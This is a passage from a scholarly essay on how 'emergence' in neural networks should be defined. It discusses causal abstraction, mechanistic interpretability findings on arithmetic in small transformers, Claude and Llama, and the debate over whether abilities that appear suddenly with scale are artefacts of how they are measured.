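Liu and Zhang propose a general definition that covers many such comparisons. They represent each description as a category, a collection of objects with arrows between them that can be combined, and each coarse-graining as a functor, a map that respects those combinations. A coarse-graining counts as emergent relative to a chosen attribute if it is of a permitted kind, does more than relabel the description, and improves the attribute. In one example, they merge the 450 nodes of a network into nine communities. The merged network scores higher on all three of their measures of cohesion when the communities are loosely connected, but lower on all three when they are arranged in a ring, so not every simplification counts as emergent. The definition is clear once someone has chosen the attribute and the permitted maps, but Liu and Zhang admit that a careless choice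 would show only that a description scores well on a measure picked to favour it. They also acknowledge that their examples don't construct the categories and functors in full, so the mathematics adds less there than the comparison of scores does.

### Coarse variables inside a language model

Krakauer and colleagues propose a more specific definition for language models, reserving "emergence" for cases where a network succeeds at a task and the part responsible for that success has formed new coarse-grained representations. Besides a high score, researchers would need to find a smaller set of internal variables that explains or predicts the model's behaviour without reference to individual weights and activations.

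They list five conditions and say that at least some of them should hold:

- Adding more components produces a new organisation with a simpler description.
- The system changes abruptly, as in a phase transition, into a form that needs a new description.
- The model uses compressed representations to work more accurately or efficiently.
- The model finds a new set of basic patterns, a kind of alphabet, for encoding regularities.
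- Abilities that it gained from one task help with different ones.

Unlike the complement definition, this one can distinguish networks that give the same answers. A stored table of the four answers to exclusive-or has no coarse variable between input and output. In the sum network, x1 + x2 is such a variable, because the output depends on the inputs only through it. The definition also rules out labelling each state by its eventual answer, because the network itself has to use the coarse variable, and only an outside observer uses that label.

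It is less clear whether a network's history matters. Krakauer and colleagues say that a calculator's functions are engineered and not emergent, even though engineered systems also have coarse descriptions that leave out microscopic detail. They distinguish "knowledge-out" emergence, in which simple parts following simple rules produce complex behaviour, from "knowledge-in" emergence, in which a system takes its complexity from its surroundings. Language models are "knowledge-in" systems, since training adjusts every weight to fit a vast amount of text. Krakauer and colleagues would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had in effect programmed it into the model. But training shapes all of a model's capabilities to some extent, so this condition may exclude the cases that the definition is meant to pick out. It seems better to drop the reference to history and keep the requirement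 about internal variables.

Krakauer and colleagues' main example of possible evidence is OthelloGPT, a small model trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues reported that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues accept that this could be emergence through compression, but they note that another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", which would make it less compact than it first seemed. They also thought there was only weak evidence that the representation caused the model's choice of moves. Causal evidence comes from changing internal variables and observing the effect, and a good behavioural score can't replace it.

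### Emergent capability and emergent intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence, which they define as the internal use of coarse-grainings to solve a broad range of problems. People often do this by analogy, as when they apply the inverse square law, with small changes, to gravity, electrostatics and acoustics. Krakauer and colleagues describe intelligence as doing "more with less", and they don't think a mathematician is just a large collection of calculators. In 2025 they judged that language models had at best shown emergent capabilities, not emergent intelligence.

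In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) replies that most human thinking would fail this test. In experiments by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak in 1980, people read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, but in one experiment only 3 of 15 people thought of it without a hint that the story was relevant. Experts' skills are narrow too. Expert radiologists are no better than other people at finding the hidden figure in *Where's Waldo?* pictures, and when researchers changed the rules of bridge, better players found it harder to adapt than weaker ones.

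Kilov concludes that experts mostly do "more with more", by learning a great many specific patterns. He argues that if we still call these experts intelligent, we should say the same of an "archipelago of experts", an artificial system of millions of specialised modules with no unifying principles.

This is a strong objection to the idea that intelligence always requires elegant general principles, but a weaker one to the view that such principles are an important part of human intelligence. In one of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, everyone solved the problem when told to use the story. People could use the general idea once someone pointed it out, and Krakauer and colleagues also stress how quickly a sentence of instruction can change what a person can do.

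The dispute does not affect the definition of emergent capability, because a specialised skill can have coarse variables of its own. Kilov cites William Chase and Herbert Simon's finding that chess experts remember positions from real games much better than novices do, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. A natural explanation is that experts remember familiar groups of pieces instead of single ones. This grouping would be a coarse-graining that works only for chess, so each specialised skill in Kilov's archipelago could be an emergent capability even if the whole system lacked emergent intelligence.

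## What do the mechanisms found inside trained networks show?

Krakauer and colleagues' definition of emergence requires a network to use coarse variables of its own. To test whether it does, researchers have to intervene on its internal states. Causal abstraction is a theory of such experiments. Under this theory, a network matches a simpler algorithm if corresponding interventions on the two always give corresponding results. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by their internal mechanisms.

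This gives us a testable counterpart to realisation. An algorithm specifies the steps between input and output, which the role that defines exclusive-or does not, so we can test whether something in a network carries out each step.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that calculates its value from other variables. An intervention overrides one of these rules and sets the variable to a chosen value. Let τ translate the network's states into the algorithm's states, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. For every intervention i that ω covers, a match requires that

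τ(the network's state after i) = the algorithm's state after ω(i).

This is like Butterfield's commuting condition, with interventions in place of steps in time. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the condition doesn't specify where the network represents each variable of the algorithm. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern's constructive abstraction (2019) does, by giving each variable of the algorithm its own group of lower-level variables and a rule for reading its value from them. The groups can't overlap, and some lower-level variables may belong to none.

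For the sum network, a natural candidate is the algorithm "OR and not AND". Let h1 stand for OR and h2 for AND, with the usual threshold of 0.5. On the input (1, 1), h1 is 2, h2 is 1 and y is 0. If we replace h2 with its value on the input (1, 0), which is 0, y becomes 2, which counts as 1. The same intervention in the algorithm leaves OR on and turns AND off, so the algorithm also outputs 1.

We can check every intervention of this kind because h1 takes only the values 0, 1 and 2, and h2 only 0 and 1.

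| h1 | h2 | y | Output read as | OR | AND | OR and not AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The match is perfect, although only three of these rows occur without an intervention. The match would fail if we could set h1 to any number. For example, with h1 at 3 and h2 at 1, y is 1, but the algorithm predicts 0. Researchers usually avoid this kind of mismatch by substituting only values that some input produces.

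The difference network fails the test. If we replace h2 on the input (1, 1) by its value from (1, 0), h2 and y both stay at 0, whereas the algorithm predicts that y becomes 1. Interpreting the hidden units differently wouldn't help, because both are 0 for (0, 0) and for (1, 1), while OR is 0 for the first input and 1 for the second. The difference network instead matches the algorithm "x1 and not x2, or x2 and not x1". The sum network can't match this algorithm, because its hidden units have the same values for (1, 0) and (0, 1). So causal abstraction can distinguish two networks that have the same capability.

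Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger and others studied a network that takes two pairs of objects as input and outputs whether both pairs show the same relation, "same" or "different". The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. They couldn't find a separate group of units for each comparison, but the algorithm did match the network after they rotated the space of a hidden layer's activations. A rotation describes the same activations along new axes, each of which can combine many units. Geiger and colleagues therefore say that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some suitable redescription of the network.

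### How networks add

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, give one of the most complete accounts of an algorithm that a network learned by training. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small network of the type behind most language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 pairs and learned to get nearly all of the rest right. Its method treats numbers as positions on a circle:

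1. It turns each number a into an angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It stores the sine and cosine of the angle.
2. It combines these by trigonometry, for example with cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).
3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. The remainder takes care of itself, because adding 113 to a number turns its angle through whole circles.
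4. It adds up the scores for five frequencies, which are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. But at frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies had equal weight, the wrong answer would total about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

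This formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores, though its fit to individual units is only approximate. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, and when they removed all the others, it did slightly better than before. The other 5% of the variance doesn't seem to help the network, because replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduces the error on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10^−7 to 4.7 × 10^−8. So the mechanism almost fully explains why this network gets its answers right. But this network has only one task, while a language model uses the same weights for many.

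Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic had released for general use. For the sum 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other computes its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together these are enough to determine the answer, because only one of any ten consecutive whole numbers ends in 5. When someone asks the model how it got 95, its reply describes carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school, so its explanation is poor evidence of its mechanism.

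This result covers much less of the model's behaviour than Nanda and colleagues' result. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* relies on attribution graphs, which trace some of the steps from one prompt to the response. The researchers use the graphs to form hypotheses, then test them by perturbing the model. Anthropic says that the method reveals only part of what happens inside the model. Even a complete graph for 36 + 59 would not show that the model adds other numbers in the same way. The definition of adding in terms of weights covers every sum, but it does not describe how the model adds.

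### Can any algorithm be made to match?

If we may redescribe a network before we compare it with an algorithm, we have to decide which redescriptions to allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that allowing all of them makes matching trivial. Their alignment maps are reversible functions that redescribe the activations of each layer. The proof makes five assumptions:

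- One can list the possible inputs, as with strings of text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish any two inputs.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task matches the network under some map. If a layer distinguishes every input, the map can in effect look up which input the network received and compute the algorithm's variables from it. When we change one of those variables, the map can select activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. The map then performs the computation that we wanted to attribute to the network.

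The theorem doesn't apply to the sum network because the network's hidden layer doesn't distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1). It is more likely to apply to large networks. Sutter and colleagues show that, if we ignore rounding, a transformer with random initial weights almost certainly keeps all its inputs distinct.

The theorem requires that the network and the algorithm both already give the right answers, so "any network matches any algorithm", as people sometimes summarise it, is too strong. In one of the experiments, a model reads a sentence such as "Ann and Bob found a coin, and Bob gave it to" and has to continue with "Ann". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. The researchers measured how often the model gave the answer that the algorithm predicted after an intervention. With nonlinear maps, the match was perfect even for models with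 random weights, which can't do the task and so aren't covered by the theorem. With rotations, the match was close to perfect only in the trained model, and it rose during training roughly as the model's accuracy did.

Geiger and colleagues find these experiments somewhat reassuring because they read them as showing that the required maps are strikingly hard to learn. That fits only one of the algorithms, whose intermediate variable was a copy of the first input. Its match stayed at about 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to maps that were too small. The maps for other algorithms were quite learnable. Another result is more reassuring. The match broke down when the test sentences contained names that the map had not seen in training, so the map had partly memorised its examples.

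The problem is older than this research. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 attacked the idea that a physical object performs a computation whenever some mapping connects its states to the computation's states. Over a minute, a rock passes through many slightly different states. If we label the first with the first state of a computation, the second with the second and so on, then by that standard the rock performs any computation we like. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an object must also mirror the causal relations among the computation's parts, which the labelled rock doesn't do. Those relations include what would have happened if a part had been in a different state.

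Geiger and colleagues read the 2025 theorem as a stronger triviality argument, because its maps do satisfy causal requirements of the kind Chalmers wanted. But Putnam's argument threatens the claim that an object computes anything in particular. The theorem starts with a network that already gives the right answers, so it threatens only claims about how the network achieves this capability.

### Linear maps and the carried one

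An obvious repair is to allow only linear maps, which can't look anything up. A further exclusive-or network shows that this isn't enough. Give it four hidden units, u00, u01, u10 and u11, each of which is 1 for its own input and 0 for the other three. The output is

y = u01 + u10.

This network looks up the answer, and u00 and u11 have no effect on its output y. They still carry information, because u11 equals the AND of the inputs and 1 − u00 equals their OR. To test whether the network implements the algorithm "OR and not AND", we can set u11 to 0 on the input (1, 1). The algorithm then predicts 1, but y stays at 0, so the network has so far failed the test, as it should.

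Now describe the hidden layer by four different numbers, namely u00, u11, the total s of all four units, and the difference u01 − u10. This is a reversible linear map. In the new terms,

y = s − u00 − u11.

If we set u11 to 0 while holding the other three numbers fixed, the total has to stay at 1, so u01 and u10 both rise to 0.5 and y becomes 1. Since s is 1 for every input, y is always OR minus AND, so every intervention gives the predicted answer. The lookup network now matches an algorithm it doesn't use, because under the map, changing a unit that has no effect on the output also changes two units that control it.

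Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, call this kind of match a parasite feature. It links a direction in which the activations differ between inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. They prove that such features exist for linear maps if the two directions separate the inputs and outputs clearly enough, and for rotations under stricter assumptions. In one experiment, they made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether a language model preferred a singular or a plural verb, although the model does not ordinarily choose between them by gender.

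Their second experiment tests a rule that a model might well follow. In two-digit addition, a carry variable would record whether the units add up to more than 9. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry, so replacing the carry with its value from a sum that doesn't need one should change the answer to 81. The researchers tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta language model that gets 99.1% of such sums right. Rotations had failed to find a carry variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map found one. Changing its value changed the model's answers much as changing the carry in the algorithm would.

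Further checks suggested that the model doesn't use it. One direction in the activations separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while moving the activations along a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10. When the researchers removed both directions, accuracy fell only to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13. The drop is a little more than chance would suggest but far too small for a variable that addition depends on. Sutter and colleagues note that language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component, so the removal is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use the variable.

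The carry algorithm therefore explains almost none of Llama's addition, although the intervention test alone had seemed to support it. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argued in 2025 that language models add by trigonometry, which would be closer to the method used by Nanda and colleagues' small network.

### Many explanations of one network

Even in a very small network, several explanations can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or. They searched it exhaustively for circuits running from the inputs to the output and found 85 that compute exclusive-or perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit's units could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways. They also tested two algorithms by intervention and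 found 159 ways to map them onto the network that passed perfectly, with at least one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but going beyond about four gates did not reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

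Some of this variety comes from weak tests. In the sum network, for instance, we could read h1 as exclusive-or by counting 1 as "on" and both 0 and 2 as "off". This reading is right in every normal run, but an intervention rules it out. If we set h2 to 0 on the input (1, 1), both hidden units have the same readings as in a normal run on (0, 0), so any algorithm built on these readings has to give the same answer in both cases. But the network gives y = 2 in the first case and y = 0 in the second.

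Interventions don't remove all the variety, though, as the 159 perfect matches show. Méloux and colleagues use "incompatible" broadly, for any two explanations that posit different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Two such explanations can both be true, because a network may contain two circuits that can each perform the task. If a circuit performs the task alone, its parts are sufficient for that task, but the full network may not rely on them.

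In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether we should expect a unique explanation. Biologists describe an organism in terms of organs, cells or molecules without treating one of these as the true decomposition. Williams and colleagues think we should judge a decomposition of a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and control. This view is convincing for descriptions at different levels of detail, but it helps less when two proposed algorithms at the same level imply that the network uses different variables, because then we want to know which one to rely on for untested inputs.

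### Restricting the maps

Researchers most often try to rule out contrived matches by allowing only rotations or other linear maps, because a later layer can easily read what an earlier one stores linearly. This restriction blocks the lookup trick behind the 2025 theorem but not parasite features, and it could also miss real variables. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store them in a form that no linear map can separate. However, Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a large pretrained language model stores a causal variable nonlinearly.

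One can also limit how much a map may amplify activations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network's representations with linear maps that can't increase the length of any activation vector, so they can't amplify a weak signal. A network may still align with an algorithm in more than one way, according to the paper.

Philosophers have suggested other limits, such as requiring the internal states to be natural in some sense, or requiring an independent account of what they represent. On one such account, which Geiger and colleagues discuss, a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state could be wrong. Llama's supposed carry variable carries the relevant information, but the model apparently doesn't use it. In the lookup network, u11 carries the information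 that both inputs are on, but the network doesn't use it.

This suggests we should require that removing the variable damages the capability. Méloux and colleagues similarly propose that an explanation should justify what it leaves out. The lookup network also matches the difference network's algorithm, with u10 and u01 as its two variables. Removing those units stops the network from computing exclusive-or, while removing u00 and u11 changes nothing. So the removal test identifies the right algorithm here, although it can mislead us in a network with backup components.

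Geiger and colleagues prefer to keep a permissive definition of implementation and set stricter requirements for a good explanation, especially that it predict behaviour on new inputs. They cite work from 2025 in which locating such variables inside language models helped predict how the models would answer unfamiliar versions of a task. This requirement also counts against the maps that failed on new names. It seems sensible to include it in the definition of implementation, since otherwise the lookup network could count as implementing "OR and not AND".

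Krakauer and colleagues' definition has the same problem. Whether a network has coarse variables depends on which maps we allow, so anyone who claims that a capability is emergent in their sense should state the base, the allowed maps, the inputs and the tests for use.

### Sorting the cases

In each case in the table below, the network's structure and conditions of use realise the capability. The cases differ in how much of the mechanism researchers know, whether the contributions of its parts simply add up, and whether coarse variables describe the process well.

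| Case | Known mechanism? | Non-aggregative? | Good coarse variables? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or in the sum network | Yes, completely | Yes | Yes, OR and AND |
| Exclusive-or in the difference network | Yes, completely | Only slightly | Yes, x1 − x2 |
| Exclusive-or in the lookup network | Yes, completely | Yes, because exchanging outgoing weights can break it | None that it uses |
| Addition modulo 113 | Yes, almost completely | Yes | Yes, angles at five frequencies |
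| Two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Partly, for traced prompts | Yes, for traced prompts | Yes, rough size and last digit |
| Two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B | Not the carry algorithm, on present evidence | Not tested here | The carry variable failed |
| Translation in a large language model | Not as a whole | Probably | Not established |

Two of the entries on aggregativity need explaining. In an ideal version of the modular addition algorithm, each frequency alone would rank the right answer first, so their contributions to accuracy overlap instead of adding up. In Claude, one path gives the answer's rough size and the other gives its last digit. Either result alone leaves several candidates, but the two together leave only one.

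The lookup network and modular addition both have fully known mechanisms, but only modular addition has coarse variables. So a definition of "emergent" based on one column would sort these capabilities differently from a definition based on another.

Failing to find a mechanism doesn't show that none exists. Every capability of a network has a mechanism in the broad sense of components whose organised activity produces a result, since the weights and the program produce each answer. "No mechanism exists" can only mean that none of a stated kind exists, such as a set of variables that matches a given algorithm under permitted maps. We can sometimes prove this. The sum network can't implement the difference network's algorithm, however we read its hidden layer, because that layer has lost information the algorithm needs.

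For a large model, the evidence that a mechanism is absent is usually just a failed search. The researchers may have looked in the wrong layer or allowed too few maps, or the model may use an algorithm that nobody has thought of. Any of these could explain why a search using rotations found no carry variable in Llama. A model that adds by rotating angles, for example, doesn't need to carry.

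## Is a capability that appears suddenly with scale emergent relative to mechanisms?

The experiments on circuits and coarse variables each examine one trained network. Most claims about emergent abilities instead compare models of different sizes. They follow *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Typically, models score no better than chance up to some size, and well above chance beyond it. GPT-3, for example, began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, and four- and five-digit numbers at 175 billion.

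A capability can meet this definition and still be fully realised, as GPT-3's arithmetic is. Sudden appearance and complex organisation can also each occur without the other. Suppose each unit in a series of networks adds 0.1 to a total, and the network outputs 1 only if the total exceeds 0.5. Networks with up to five units never output 1, and all larger ones do. The change is abrupt, although the units' contributions simply add up. Suppose instead that the task is to compute exclusive-or for 100 separate pairs of bits. The nth network contains n copies of the sum network, one for each of the first n pairs, and outputs 0 for the rest. On average it gets 50 + n/2 pairs right, so its score rises linearly and predictably with n. But each copy is non-aggregative, since exchanging its hidden units' outgoing weights destroys its capability.

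An ability can meet Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence and still be predictable by extrapolating from smaller models, although they infer the opposite. In the first series, the output before the threshold is applied is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, so someone who recorded it could predict that the answer would change at six units. If having a capability means succeeding at least 90% of the time, any ability that improves steadily from nothing is absent at one size and present at another. The definition must therefore rely mainly on the condition about prediction to separate emergent abilities from those that improve steadily.

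The parameter count at which an ability appears also varies between model families. Gopher needed 280 billion parameters to do well on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but Chinchilla needed only 70 billion with a similar amount of training computation. Wei and colleagues accept that this threshold is not a fixed property of the ability.

### Does the jump come from the measure?

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and its errors are independent. An exact-match score gives credit only if every token is right, which has probability p^L. For ten tokens:

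| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Between the first two rows, the chance of an exact match rises by a factor of about 350, while the average number of wrong tokens falls only from 5 to 1. A small test exaggerates this jump, because the first model has a 91% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

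Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models of four sizes. The models seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly when scored by exact match, but improved smoothly when scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to correct the answer. With more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either exact match or a measure that gives full marks if the model ranks the right option highest and none otherwise. The researchers also produced jumps in the scores of image networks by counting an image as reproduced only if the error fell below a cutoff.

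They acknowledge that errors are not really independent. If a model always got all ten tokens right or all ten wrong, for example, the chance of an exact match would be p, and the measure would not distort anything. They also say that language models might still have emergent abilities, and that their claim is only about some published cases.

In Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer goes further and says there is no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". But smooth improvement across model sizes can't support that claim, as the 100 pairs of bits show.

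Other researchers replied that a smooth measure isn't always useful. For example, 36 + 59 = 95. The answers 94 and 15 each have one wrong digit, so counting wrong digits scores them the same, although 94 is off by 1 and 15 is off by 80. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that on a test of unscrambling words, token edit distance was poorly correlated with exact match and hardly distinguished easy questions from hard ones. We therefore could not use a smooth curve for edit distance to predict when a model will be able to unscramble words.

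Some jumps remain under continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their pre-training loss, which measures how badly they predict text. On MMLU, accuracy improved markedly only once the loss had fallen below a certain value. The same was true of two continuous measures, the probability models gave to the correct option and the Brier score (the squared error of their probabilities).

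### Chance and the size of the model

Researchers usually train one model at each size, so a curve of scores against size also reflects luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes, varying only the random seed. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one for networks that mostly failed and one for those that mostly succeeded. Above a minimum size, the proportion of networks that mostly succeeded rose gradually, but the most common score jumped. Training a single network at each size could therefore produce either a jump or a fairly straight line.

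The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the network's loss on the worst token of each answer. They found the same pattern when they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a language model with half a billion parameters, then retrained it 80 times on text that included MMLU questions. When these questions made up 10% of the text, some copies scored close to 0 and others at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Copies of a model three times as large all scored around or above 25%. Much of this difference came from learning to answer in the multiple-choice format, so it isn't evidence of sudden gains in knowledge.

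These results count against both sides. Some individual networks either have an ability or lack it, but the size at which a network acquires it may depend partly on its random seed. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the abilities as appearing abruptly, while *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still presents their suddenness as contested. Most plausibly, harsh scoring accounts for many of the early examples but not all of them.

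### Learning where to look

If some jumps are real, something inside the network should change when they happen. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for this change in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random initialisations of each. The four tasks were:

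- copying, where the model sees a sequence followed by all but the last item of the same sequence, and has to supply that item
- repeating the end of a word that has already appeared in the text
- continuing a pattern, such as a numbered list
- working out which of two people in a sentence receives something

Some of the smallest models never learned to copy, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned earlier on average. Every Pythia model stops training at the same step, and some small models have not yet made the jump by then, so a jump during training shows up as a difference between sizes. The probability a model gave the correct token stayed very low for most of training, then rose sharply between two saved copies. Probability is a continuous measure, so exact-match scoring can't be responsible for the jump.

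The researchers then compared the copies saved just before and just after each jump. They ran the later copy on a prompt and recorded the relevance scores computed by one attention head (its attention pattern). They imposed this pattern on the earlier copy and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They did this for every head and selected the 16 with the largest effect. Imposing all 16 patterns together recovered most of the later copy's performance. In the copying task, one of these heads attended to the previous token and another attended to the token to be copied.

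This is good causal evidence that the attention patterns were what the earlier copy lacked. It doesn't show that they are the whole mechanism, because the earlier copy still had to use its own weights to turn the patterns into an answer. The imposed patterns also came from the same prompt, so for copying they already indicated the correct token. The models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were elementary. Baherwani and colleagues say larger models and harder abilities may behave differently.

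They also built an artificial task with a known correct pattern. The network receives 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more, each the parity of three particular input bits. A one-layer transformer made no progress for long periods, and then its loss fell in steps. In the step they examined, two heads together learned which three bits mattered for one of the outputs. When the researchers nudged every head towards the right positions, the network learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. Longer inputs made the patterns much harder to find, and with 32 bits the transformer learned only the simplest ones within 10,000 training steps.

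### What happens before a capability appears?

A sudden gain in capability may follow earlier changes inside the network. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained transformers of six sizes on eight tasks, including addition, sorting and multiplication, and measured RankMe, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's activations vary. On every task, RankMe collapsed within the first 1,000 training steps and then recovered. On the hard tasks, accuracy passed 50% only after that. For modular arithmetic, RankMe fell to about 2 at every model size, which fits the circular method that Nanda and colleagues found, because that method uses a sine and a cosine.

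Billa also trained a simple classifier, or probe, to read the right answer from the activations. In the smallest network, shortly before it learned addition, the probe got 75% of tokens right while the network got 43% of whole answers right. If errors were independent, 75% accuracy per token would give 56% of two-digit answers and 42% of three-digit answers, so much of this gap could come from requiring every token to be right. That requirement doesn't explain the result for copying five tokens, where the same calculation from the probe's 81% gives about 35% of whole answers, but the network got none. There the activations seem to have contained information that the network could not yet use, although the probe's own training may account for part of its success.

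The collapse is weaker evidence about mechanisms. It happens early whatever the task, so it comes before any ability that takes thousands of steps to learn. It also didn't predict which of the hard tasks the network would learn first. Nor are the collapse and recovery enough to produce the ability. Billa found the same pattern in two Pythia models on a logical deduction task. The model with 2.8 billion parameters reached 50% accuracy by the end of training, but the one with 410 million peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%.

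Billa's results also show that two reasonable measures can place the appearance of a capability at different points in training. The log-probability of the right answer crossed its halfway point 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy reached 50%, but at that earlier point the networks usually got at most 15% of answers right.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Statistics such as average word length and the number of correct words changed together at a distinct point, as the model began writing whole words instead of fragments, but the loss curves showed no break. Hong and Hong regard this as evidence that the transition is not an artefact of the measure. However, counting correct words is another exact-match measure, because every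 letter must be right, so a gradual improvement in spelling could explain part of the change.

### Emergence as steepness

Cho, in *Defining emergence*, tries to state exactly what a jump is. Let f(x, z) be the score of a network of size x, where z stands for chance factors such as the random seed, and let E_z be the average over those factors. There is "weak subjective emergence" if, for some margin δ and distance ε, there is a size x′ such that

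|E_z ∂f/∂x (x′, z)| > |E_z ∂f/∂x (x̃, z)| + δ for every x̃ more than ε away from x′.

In other words, the average score changes faster at x′ than at any size that isn't close to it. Cho calls this subjective because the researcher chooses the score, the measure of size, δ and ε. Strong subjective emergence requires such a point to exist under every one of a chosen set of rescalings of size and score.

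The ten-token example shows why rescaling matters. The chance of an exact match, p^10, rises with a slope of 0.02 at p = 0.5 and 9.1 at p = 0.99. Over the same range, the slope of its logarithm falls from 20 to 10.1, so the curve is now steepest at p = 0.5 instead of p = 0.99.

Cho warns that nothing will be strongly emergent if the set of rescalings is too broad, and suggests using all those that preserve order. That set already seems too broad, because we can rescale any smooth, steadily rising curve into a straight line, which has no steepest point. Only a break in the curve would remain after every such rescaling, and we can't distinguish a break from a steep stretch by testing a limited number of model sizes.

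Averaging over seeds can also hide that an ability is all-or-nothing. Suppose every network scores either 0 or 1, and the chance of scoring 1 rises by ten percentage points with each increase in size. The average score then rises evenly, so the ability is not emergent by Cho's definition, even though each network either has it or lacks it. Zhao and colleagues' networks came close to this pattern.

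In *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, the criterion for emergent intelligence is a limit rather than steepness. Performance must approach a definite value as the data, the model and the number of training steps all grow without bound. A score can approach its limit smoothly, so this criterion doesn't require a jump. It also doesn't identify which parts of a particular model produce an answer.

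### Can one definition join the two senses?

The work on attention patterns suggests a definition that mentions both scale and mechanisms:

> A capability is scale-emergent in a family of models if and only if it requires some mechanism that models in the family learn abruptly.

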